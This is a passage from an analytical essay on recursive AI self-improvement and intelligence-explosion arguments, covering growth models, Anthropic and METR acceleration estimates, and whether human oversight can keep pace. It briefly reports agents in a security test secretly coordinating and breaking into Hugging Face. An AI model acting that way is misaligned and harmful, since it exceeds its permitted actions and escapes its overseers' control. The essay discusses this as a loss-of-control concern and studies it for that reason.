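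Chollet imagines a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He concludes that people's surroundings limit what they achieve more than their brains do. Jebari and Lundborg start from much the same facts but infer only that the transition would probably be prolonged.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang took a similar position in a 2021 New Yorker article, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. De Vries, in *Until Its Time Comes*, quotes Chiang's view that recursive self-improvement happens at the level of "human civilization as a whole". Part of Chiang's argument was that very clever people haven't found a way to raise their own intelligence, let alone to design a mind that could design a better one.

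His other argument concerns compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a computer can run. Suppose a new compiler takes ten minutes to translate a large program, but the programs it produces run twice as fast as those from the old compiler. If it translates its own code, the resulting compiler does the same job in five minutes. Translating the code again produces an identical compiler, so there is no further improvement until somebody writes better code for the compiler.

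The compiler argument shows that a program doesn't improve indefinitely just by working on itself. However, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, so a machine might supply the missing step. It would also have to think of a better design, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test did badly. The IQ argument is weaker, because developers can copy and edit a model, which people can't do with their own brains.

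### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He says he is only testing Chollet's arguments against an explosion, not making the whole case for one.

Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats chance when we average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that most of those problems have no pattern to find, while the real world is full of patterns. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails,

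probability that the next flip is heads = (*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2).

The rule starts by giving heads a probability of one half, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about two thirds. It is more general than a rule that always gives 73 per cent, because it adapts to any bias. But it misses the pattern when heads and tails alternate, which a person would soon notice, so the person is more general still. Yudkowsky is right that the theorem doesn't prevent a machine from being more general than people in the actual world. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's doubts about a single scale remain, since other minds may not be as easy to rank as these three predictors.

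Chollet also argues that a mind needs the right body, surroundings and upbringing. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company don't fully acquire language. Yudkowsky agrees that every mind needs some experience, but says this doesn't show that minds need much. Human Go players learn from masters and a long record of past games, but the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them all without either, after playing against itself for three days.

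This reply only partly succeeds. It shows that a machine can sometimes do without inherited culture, but Go is an unusually favourable case because a computer can reproduce the game perfectly and play it millions of times. Nobody has a comparable simulator for a hospital or a chemical plant. AI research is somewhere in between, since the experiments run on computers but can take weeks and use many chips.

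Chollet asks why people with extraordinary IQs don't solve every outstanding problem or take over the world. Yudkowsky answers that humans build rockets even though the cleverest chimpanzees don't. He is right that we can't infer from differences among people what a very different mind could do. But Vinding's point about timing also applies, since humans reached the Moon long after their brains evolved.

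Yudkowsky disputes the claim that only civilisation can build better minds, pointing out that single programs have surpassed everything civilisation had learned about playing chess and Go. He also cites a chess game that Garry Kasparov won in 1999 against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. Yudkowsky thinks human groups combine their brainpower inefficiently because people can communicate only by talking and writing. These games refute any general rule that one agent can't outdo a civilisation. They are less convincing as evidence about building AI, which takes equipment as well as thought. A crowd choosing one move at a time is also a poor model of a laboratory, where people do different jobs.

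Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI is probably his weakest. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times as fast but use ordinary computers, and guesses that progress would be about 50 times as fast. If researchers alternated between thinking and waiting for results, a 50-fold gain would mean thinking took up 98 per cent of their time. Faster computers would then make almost no difference, yet Yudkowsky thinks computers 1,000 times as fast might make progress up to five times as fast. Both guesses can be right only if researchers can substitute one resource for the other, for instance by thinking harder about smaller experiments. Even if his figures are far too high, it is hard to believe faster thinking would make no difference.

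Finally, Chollet says that self-improving systems tend to grow linearly, or to slow down, because the parts that don't improve hold back the rest. Yudkowsky answers that the world economy has grown exponentially. This refutes Chollet's general claim, but an economy growing by a few per cent a year isn't exploding. Yudkowsky also broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear, and blames bureaucracy without giving evidence. Bloom and colleagues have a better-supported explanation, which is that each doubling takes more researchers, and this might apply to machines too.

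Yudkowsky expects intelligent agents to find ways around bottlenecks, as farmers and traders did when growing populations needed more wheat. He imagines an AI that can design proteins well enough to build its own biological machinery and no longer needs most of the human economy. But past societies often took generations to get around a shortage, and the protein example depends on an ability the AI would first have to acquire. Chollet's point about bottlenecks is still a reason to expect delays, but it doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

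### Intelligence as a society

In a newer version of the objection, an intelligence explosion could happen, but a single mind wouldn't cause it. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, describe earlier leaps in intelligence as new forms of social organisation. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy he was helping to run.

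They see the same pattern inside AI models. In earlier work, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 solve hard problems partly by producing an internal debate, with questions and corrections from different points of view. The models developed this behavior even though developers had rewarded them only for correct answers. When the researchers strengthened the conversational element, the models became more accurate.

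Evans and his co-authors expect the next intelligence explosion to involve billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents, and to resemble the growth of a city. The history they describe is good evidence against picturing superintelligence as one isolated brain, but it doesn't show how fast a society of people and machines would improve, because cities can grow slowly or quickly. They also say that the explosion "is already here", which is true only if "explosion" no longer implies a sudden leap beyond human abilities.

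Farrell and Shalizi are more sceptical in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with markets and bureaucracies, which also help people use knowledge that no individual has. All three work by simplifying. For example, grain merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. But the grades also let the owners of grain stores mix good wheat with bad and keep the profit, at the farmers' expense.

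Farrell and Shalizi argue that AI can't simply replace such institutions. Developers train models to do well on average, so the models may do badly in rare cases without warning. An official who meets an unusual case can rethink what a rule is for, whereas an algorithm may apply the rule even where it doesn't fit. Many decisions also involve goals that can't be measured on a common scale. During the Second World War, the US War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones, and better calculation alone couldn't have settled how much hardship civilians should bear so that the army could have more tanks.

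This is a strong argument against handing a government over to an AI system. It is weaker against self-improvement in AI research, where Chan and colleagues note that many measures of success are clear. A laboratory can check, for example, whether a new training method reaches the same score with half the computing power. But the argument still applies to choosing research directions, because the training data doesn't contain new ideas.

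### A society of machines

The society that improves itself could also consist mostly of machines. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) says that large models let people benefit from what others have learned, and uses this to argue against treating models as intelligent agents. But the same point also implies that a model inherits much of the techne that people have written down.

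Models are also learning to use tools. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examined whether models that do well on one test also do well on others. On a set of four tests, a single general factor explained 92 per cent of the differences between models released in 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among later ones. Krakauer links the change to models that pass some of their reasoning to outside tools. The later group contained only four models, so this is weak evidence of a trend, but it suggests that machines' ability, like people's, can lie partly in tools.

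Copying could then turn one capable model into a large workforce. Chan and colleagues consider AI that matches experts at AI research and costs about as much to run as today's systems. They estimate that one leading developer could use its computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. At the current rate of efficiency gains, this workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much.

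*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways such a workforce could improve. Suppose a company's chips can run a million AI workers that can do ten kinds of research task, with 100,000 workers on each. If a new model can do twenty kinds, the company can assign only 50,000 workers to each. It needs fewer humans but has no more AI workers than before. If engineers instead halve the computing power each worker uses, the same chips can run two million. A self-sustaining loop therefore needs gains in efficiency as well as in the range of tasks AI can do.

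A million workers also need organisation. Evans and colleagues note that an AI agent can already copy itself, give each copy a different part of a problem and combine the results. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately coordinated through a makeshift message board during a security test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues cite this as a warning about losing control of AI, and it also shows that agents can organise themselves without being told to.

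Organising a break-in is much easier than running a research programme for years. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so a thousand of them may agree on a mistake. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment also made little use of criticism from AI reviewers.

### Computers that build computers

Firms already use computers to design better computers, as Vinding's example of Intel illustrates. *When Machines Improve Machines* also quotes Ramez Naam's 2010 observation that Intel's and Google's percentage growth slowed as they got larger. Vinding adds that even with a million times as many agents writing software, shortages of hardware and energy would soon hold them back. He therefore thinks asking whether intelligence can explode is basically the same as asking whether the economy can.

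Naam's evidence is indirect. A company's growth can slow because it is running out of customers, even while its products improve as fast as ever. Chan and colleagues also note that AI, unlike chip-design software, could take over a growing share of the research until people do none of it.

The size of that share matters a great deal. If machines do half of a project instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the project goes twice as fast. At 90 per cent it goes 10 times as fast, and at 99 per cent 100 times. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent within about half a year in 2026. If that were a share of working time, the work would go at most 1.35 times as fast. Vinding's comparison with Intel therefore fits the present fairly well but may be a poor guide to a laboratory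 that automates nearly everything.

Vinding's argument that intelligence is the economy is most convincing over the long run. Better software can get more out of existing chips without more steel or wheat, so AI could improve for a while without the rest of the economy growing faster. How long depends on how much better the software can get and how many experiments are needed to find the improvements.

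### What copying leaves out

Written technical knowledge is easy to copy, but people often know how to do things they can't fully describe. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins published a study of laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none had succeeded from written instructions alone. Every successful team had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, though such contact didn't guarantee success.

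Forethought expects similar tacit skill to delay the automation of chip research, where specialists pass knowledge from master to apprentice. Most of these specialists don't work for AI companies, so those companies can't easily collect data on what they do. AI research has less of this problem because its researchers work on computers, and their employers can record the code they write, the experiments they run and much of what they say to each other. The difficult part is getting a skill into the first model, since every copy of that model will then have it.

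Laboratories and factories are harder to duplicate. A company could copy an AI chemist a thousand times in an afternoon, but if it had only ten instruments, most of the copies would be waiting to use one.

Trust doesn't transfer automatically either. A hospital may rely on a surgeon because of her record, but a new AI system has no record, however well it reasons. Identical copies could build a record quickly because experience with any of them is evidence about all of them. For the same reason, a serious failure by one copy would damage confidence in the rest.

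AI systems generally lack the legal standing to own property or sign contracts in their own name, as corporations can. But a company can do both on its AI's behalf, so this hardly matters when a laboratory uses its own model on its own chips. It would matter more if a society of machines tried to buy land or build a factory without human partners.

### Three feedback loops

How much these obstacles matter depends on what the machines are trying to improve. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training data, which produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips. Forethought's three types of intelligence explosion are combinations of these loops.

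| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | What it needs from the existing economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | Installed chips, electricity and data |
| Chip technology | Research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | Specialists' knowledge, physical experiments and chip factories |
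| Chip production | All work in building and running chip factories, including mining and transport | Years to build a factory | Raw materials, energy, construction and advanced robots |

Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in this order. Software comes first because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can study their own staff. Some delays in software development are also avoidable, since developers can keep improving an existing model between long training runs. Chip production comes last because it involves many kinds of physical work, and robots have improved relatively slowly.

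Even the software loop needs more than programming skill. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the computing power for training models, running them and testing ideas, and a shortage of any one could hold back the whole loop. If AI can handle only some of the research, a shortage of human labour could also hold it back. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), eleven researchers raised computing power as a possible limit and five raised data. Two thought AI would produce ideas easily but have more trouble telling good ones from bad.

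Forethought nevertheless thinks software could improve a long way on existing chips. It supposes that the first AI to match top human experts will take about 10²⁹ calculations to train, compared with about 10²⁴ for a person's learning. Matching human efficiency would therefore be a 100,000-fold improvement, and Forethought guesses that a further ten-million-fold improvement might be possible. It estimates that chip technology could improve about a millionfold, and that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth. All these figures are very uncertain, and the ten-million-fold guess depends on how far the human brain is from the best possible learner.

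If the software loop were too weak, progress would depend much more on the techne of the wider economy. Forethought describes a gradual scenario in which AI at first improves at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, because it has to wait for new chips and factories. As machines do more of the work of building these, progress speeds up until the computing power available to AI, adjusted for better software, doubles every few months or faster. Jebari and Lundborg would then be right that dependence on tools and institutions had prolonged the transition, but it would still end in an explosion.

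## Would machine self-improvement speed up or slow down?

When AI does AI research, each improvement gives it more research ability but also leaves the remaining improvements harder to find. Self-improvement speeds up if research ability grows faster than the difficulty, and slows down if it doesn't. Estimates differ on which grows faster. But at Anthropic, models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and AI seems to be the main reason.

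### Researchers and harder ideas

Economists usually describe this race with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

In AI research, *A* is software efficiency, meaning how much work the software gets out of a given amount of computing power. *L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* is a constant for how productive each of them is.

The exponent *λ* measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If it were 1, doubling the number of researchers would make progress twice as fast. It is usually below 1 because people who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6).

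The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of *A* falls by about 24 per cent each time *A* doubles.

When people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers. When AI does it, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If *C* is the computing power that runs them, then *L* = *C* × *A*. Forethought puts this into Jones's equation and holds *C* fixed, which gives

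d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ, where *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*.

The earlier calculation of crossing times used this equation. Growth accelerates if *r* is above 1, which happens when *λ* is larger than *β*. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the last. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. If *β* is 0.8 instead, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

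| | *β* = 0.4 (*r* = 1.2) | *β* = 0.6 (*r* = 1) | *β* = 0.8 (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| Twentieth doubling | 26 days | 12 months | 14 years |
| Total for the first ten | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |

Progress can still be fast when *r* is below 1, because companies keep buying chips. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.8, efficiency would in the long run double three times for every doubling of computing power (*λ* ÷ (*β* − *λ*) = 3). If people did the research, efficiency would double only 0.75 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. Replacing them with AI could therefore make long-run progress four times as fast without self-sustaining acceleration, provided that computing power grew as fast as the human workforce would have.

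### Where the numbers come from

Researchers can estimate the ratio *λ* ÷ *β* from past growth, although they can't observe either parameter directly. When growth is steady, *A* doubles *λ* ÷ *β* times for each doubling of research effort, so a ratio above 1 means *r* is above 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the ratio at about 1, because AI software became roughly three times as efficient each year while the number of staff and chips also roughly tripled. But the paper collects other estimates of progress, ranging from 1.5 times a year for training small models to 10 times a year for the whole process of building a model. If research effort tripled each year in every case, the ratio would range from 0.4 to 2.1.

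The ratio doesn't determine how strong the acceleration is, either. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.3, the ratio is 2 and *r* is 1.3. If *λ* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.1, the ratio is still 2 but *r* is 1.1.

It is also unclear whether values of *β* estimated from human research apply to machines. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that ideas get harder to find because of the nature of the problem, regardless of who is working on it. He allows one exception, that people struggle to master an ever-growing stock of knowledge and machines don't. *β* might therefore be somewhat lower for AI.

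*λ* is less likely to carry over. In the past, companies hired more researchers and bought more chips for experiments at the same time, whereas the model multiplies the researchers and leaves computing power fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If companies divide their money sensibly, each input's share of spending reflects its marginal contribution, so doubling the researchers alone would raise total research effort by only 26 per cent (2^(1/3)). A *λ* of 0.6 would in effect become 0.2, and with *β* = 0.6, *r* would fall from 1 to 0.6. Each doubling would take 32 per cent longer than the last.

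That calculation assumes that researchers and experiments can replace each other to a moderate extent. If they can't, extra AI researchers would soon add almost nothing. If AI can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, extra researchers would add more. One attempt to settle the question using changes in wages and the price of computing power was inconclusive. There is also evidence that many past improvements in AI software helped mainly with larger training runs. If so, better software would achieve less without more chips.

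On the other hand, the model accounts for the number of AI researchers but not for gains in their intelligence. Forethought calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as roughly a lower bound, because AI could work on making itself smarter as well as more efficient whenever that was more useful.

### Growth one generation at a time

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to finish a model before they can use it to build the next one. In a Forethought paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions, the philosopher Toby Ord works out what difference this makes.

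Suppose that *r* is 2, capability starts at 1, and it grows by its own square per one-year generation. In the continuous equation, capability becomes infinite after exactly one year. If it grows in yearly steps, it is only 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. This growth is faster than exponential, but capability always stays finite.

Capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if it has no upper bound and generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. If successive generations take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months (12 ÷ *n* for the *n*th), a hundred of them take about five years, 10,000 take nearly ten, and the total keeps rising without limit. If the first takes 12 months and each one after it takes half as long as the last, they all fit into two years. The gains can shrink from one generation to the next,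 as long as they add up without limit, but even enormous gains aren't sufficient if generation times don't shrink quickly enough.

Forethought thinks generation times will reach a minimum. An AI agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but if the model itself stays the same, such changes soon run out. Better training takes months, and a replacement for today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. The paper describes a plausible path in which progress starts out exponential at human speed, accelerates as AI shortens each generation, settles into a much faster exponential and finally levels off. It lists several ceilings that could stop the rise:

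- **Intelligence itself:** a perfect reasoner would still need experiments and couldn't predict everything in a chaotic system.
- **Resources:** the solar system has only one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- **Hardware:** the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **Algorithms:** the best possible neural network may make much worse use of computing power than some other design.
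- **Training data:** there may be too little information about some skills, especially those people can't put into words.
- **The starting AI:** flaws in the first system could stop progress well before any of these limits.

An explosion could therefore end with machines that are far from perfectly rational, and different explosions could end at different levels.

Growth can be unmanageable even if it has no vertical asymptote, a fixed date at which it would become infinite. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third, and so on. It never becomes infinite, but after 12 months the system is about 310 times as capable as at the start. Even if progress sped up tenfold and then accelerated no further, each year would bring a decade of progress.

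### Chalmers's thesis and Thorstad's objections

Chalmers's proportionality thesis implies that the difficulty of improving AI never outpaces AI's ability to improve itself. If a 10 per cent gain in intelligence always makes AI at least 10 per cent better at designing intelligent systems, the percentage gains don't shrink from one generation to the next. If generations are also equally long, intelligence grows at least exponentially. This growth could still be slow. As Thorstad points out, something that grows by 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Growth is much faster in one of Bostrom's models, where intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

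Chalmers supports his thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He thinks their design abilities differed relatively little, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet used up the easy ideas. He also questions whether the difference was small, and notes that people more intelligent than Turing may have been much worse at designing computers. These are good objections. Even if Chalmers is right about Turing, the example is little evidence about the hundredth improvement to a machine that is already better than people.

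Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion partly by pointing to falling research productivity. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to over forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. He also cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that semiconductor research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

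The growth model already includes diminishing returns, however, so the question is whether they are strong enough to keep progress from accelerating. The semiconductor figures suggest they might not be. In those 43 years transistor density doubled about 21 times, while research effort had to double only about four times to keep up the pace. If each doubling of density had also doubled the amount of research, progress would have accelerated. But denser chips didn't do the research, and designing them was only part of the work. Still, Thorstad's example of ideas getting harder to find also shows that the difficulty can grow slowly compared with the gains.

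*75x more capable than the best human human at AI research* responds more generally to doubts about acceleration, arguing that even if computing power stopped growing, AI research progress would grow 100 times as fast as human research progress. The argument assumes that AI able to do tasks lasting weeks or months could replace many researchers. Kirgis and colleagues' test gives some reason to doubt this, since their agents worked for days without producing an acceptable paper.

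Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The chess result depends on measuring performance in Elo points rather than odds. It is less clear what the alternative measure would be for weather forecasts.

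He supports the point with the number of transistors on a leading chip, which rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent. Anyone who finds this absurd needs another measure of intelligence and must show that it will also grow quickly. The growth model avoids the problem by measuring efficiency, but a millionfold gain in efficiency could mean a million times as many AI researchers without making any of them wiser.

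Thorstad thinks sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Forethought's mathematics supports his complaint that Chalmers generalises from one point, because whether growth eventually becomes infinite depends on returns along the whole curve. For the same reason, sceptics can't rule out an explosion by showing that returns are weak today. Weak returns would count against one, but they could become stronger later.

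### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. By its estimate, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If the ratio *λ* ÷ *β* is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which requires each point to add about 15 per cent.

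The paper's estimate of the actual gain is about 9 per cent a point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. That fourfold gain, compounded over 16 points, gives the 9 per cent figure. At that rate, 4.5 points would raise research effort by roughly half instead of doubling it.

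The true figure could easily be lower. According to the paper, the engineers' estimate is too high, and research also depends on computing power. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises the total by about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent a point. But an average can also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points, the gain over those 8 would be about 17 per cent a point, above the threshold.

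In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They say the biggest uncertainty is how much faster algorithms improve as models become more capable. AI companies could help by publishing how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents.

Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed to 55 per cent of the original, and further improvement could never cut it below 50 per cent. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple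 harvest by picking the low-hanging fruit. If the comparison holds, an agent's early contributions would be a poor guide to how much it could do later.

Something similar has happened with programming. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, human reviewers became the bottleneck.

### How much AI speeds up AI companies

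Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks how much of its research Claude does. To build it, the company sorted about 15,000 tasks from internal records into a hierarchy of 542 categories, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models rated the level of automation from 0 to 5.

The 26 per cent mentioned earlier is the share of work at level 4, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that by August 2026 AI was doing large parts of the task under close direction, or more, in over 90 per cent of the work, but nothing had reached level 5, where no person is involved. The ratings come from the company's own models, so an outside check would be valuable. They also measure who does the work, not how much faster it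 gets done.

In the same month Anthropic said it didn't believe that AI had sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic invited METR to examine this claim and gave it access to internal data for 11 weeks. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that the result applies to tasks that are easy to measure.

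METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of these could explain why it had lasted so long. Its best guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. This is slightly below Anthropic's threshold, though the range includes values well above it.

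Readers can't check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found convincing. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. These are good reasons for caution, but METR wasn't simply repeating the company's view, since its central estimate was less reassuring than Anthropic's position in August.

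Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the research work. Suppose half of earlier progress came from extra computing power, which kept growing at the same rate. Software, which supplied the other half, would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. With *λ* = 0.6, that would take about six times as much research effort (3^(1/0.6)), even before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. This is more than even the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported, so either AI helped more than they thought, *λ* is higher than 0.6, or the true acceleration was towards the lower end of METR's range.

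OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows rapid change from a lower level. It estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. Success depended heavily on the type of work. Agents completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code to run finished models.

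OpenAI also asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent. If a team with the agents and 60 per cent of its people would be as productive as the full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The choice was hypothetical, but the answer suggests a much smaller gain than fourfold.

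*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) took a sceptical view of recursive self-improvement, but it appeared in September, before METR and OpenAI published these figures. However, OpenAI's success rates are its own estimates, and its agents still fail at more than half of even the two-to-four-hour tasks.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed. He stresses that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the essential stages of training without human help. A bottleneck at those stages might not become visible until AI had taken over the easier work.

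A doubling of pace alone does not show that the feedback sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. The resulting "reproduction number" works much like Yudkowsky's *k*, and improvement amplifies itself when the number is above 1. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

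Anthropic's test scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. A useful new tool could cause a single speedup like that, after which scores would keep rising at the new rate. If the feedback from machine self-improvement were self-sustaining, the rate itself would keep increasing, even if the company stopped adding staff and chips.

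## Could human organisations keep up with machines that improve?

People get more done with AI tools, but some organisations have kept up with the extra output partly by checking less of it. This matters for the last step of the techne argument, in which Jebari and Lundborg conclude that human organisations could control AI because the transition to superior machines would take a long time.

A slow change isn't always controllable. Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria, and eighty years of notice haven't been enough to stop resistance. Extra time gives people control over AI only if each new AI tool makes them more capable quickly enough to supervise the next one. The tools also have to stay under human direction, since a tool nobody can direct adds nothing to human techne.

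### Go and chess players

Professional Go players improved after machines overtook them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move raised or lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play had changed little for more than sixty years, then rose soon after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more previously unrecorded moves, and these became more likely to be good.

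Because a program judged the moves, players who copied programs would score well. But copying its ideas also improves their play, since the program is stronger than any human. Tournament rules stop players from consulting a program during a game, so they had to learn its ideas well enough to use them alone.

Chess players tried working with computers during games. In 1998 Garry Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer, a month after beating him 4–0 without computers. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any mix of people and computers, two American amateurs with three computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov attributed their result to their skill at managing the programs, and reported that teams of people and computers had beaten even the strongest computers playing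 alone.

That advantage had largely disappeared by the mid-2010s, because the programs made fewer mistakes that a person could correct. Suppose a player disagrees with her program ten times in a game, and each disagreement matters equally. If she is right six times, overruling it every time puts her two good decisions ahead. If a better program leaves her right only once, overruling it every time puts her eight behind. To do better than deferring to it, she would have to recognise the one disagreement in ten where it is wrong.

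Someone who can't improve on a chess program's moves can still see whether it won, and can switch it off. The history of human-computer chess teams is good evidence that people can stop adding skill to a machine's work, but it doesn't show that they must lose authority over it. Authority is harder to use well when nobody can easily see whether the machine has succeeded, as often happens in software and research.

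### More code and less checking

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company over 28 months, covering 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests.

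| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The typical pull request got larger, so the developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces, and longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of other developers in the same month, and estimate that AI raised output about 1.5 times. Starting to use AI raised it by only about 12 per cent, and the rest of the gain built up with further use. They regard the company as close to a best case, because it didn't limit spending on AI tools.

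This is good evidence that people gain from AI tools, but it doesn't show that they gain fast enough to keep up with the machines. At METR's estimated doubling time of 89 days, AI time horizons would have grown about tenfold in the ten months the company took to double its output. The comparison is loose because output and time horizon are different quantities, but the gap is large.

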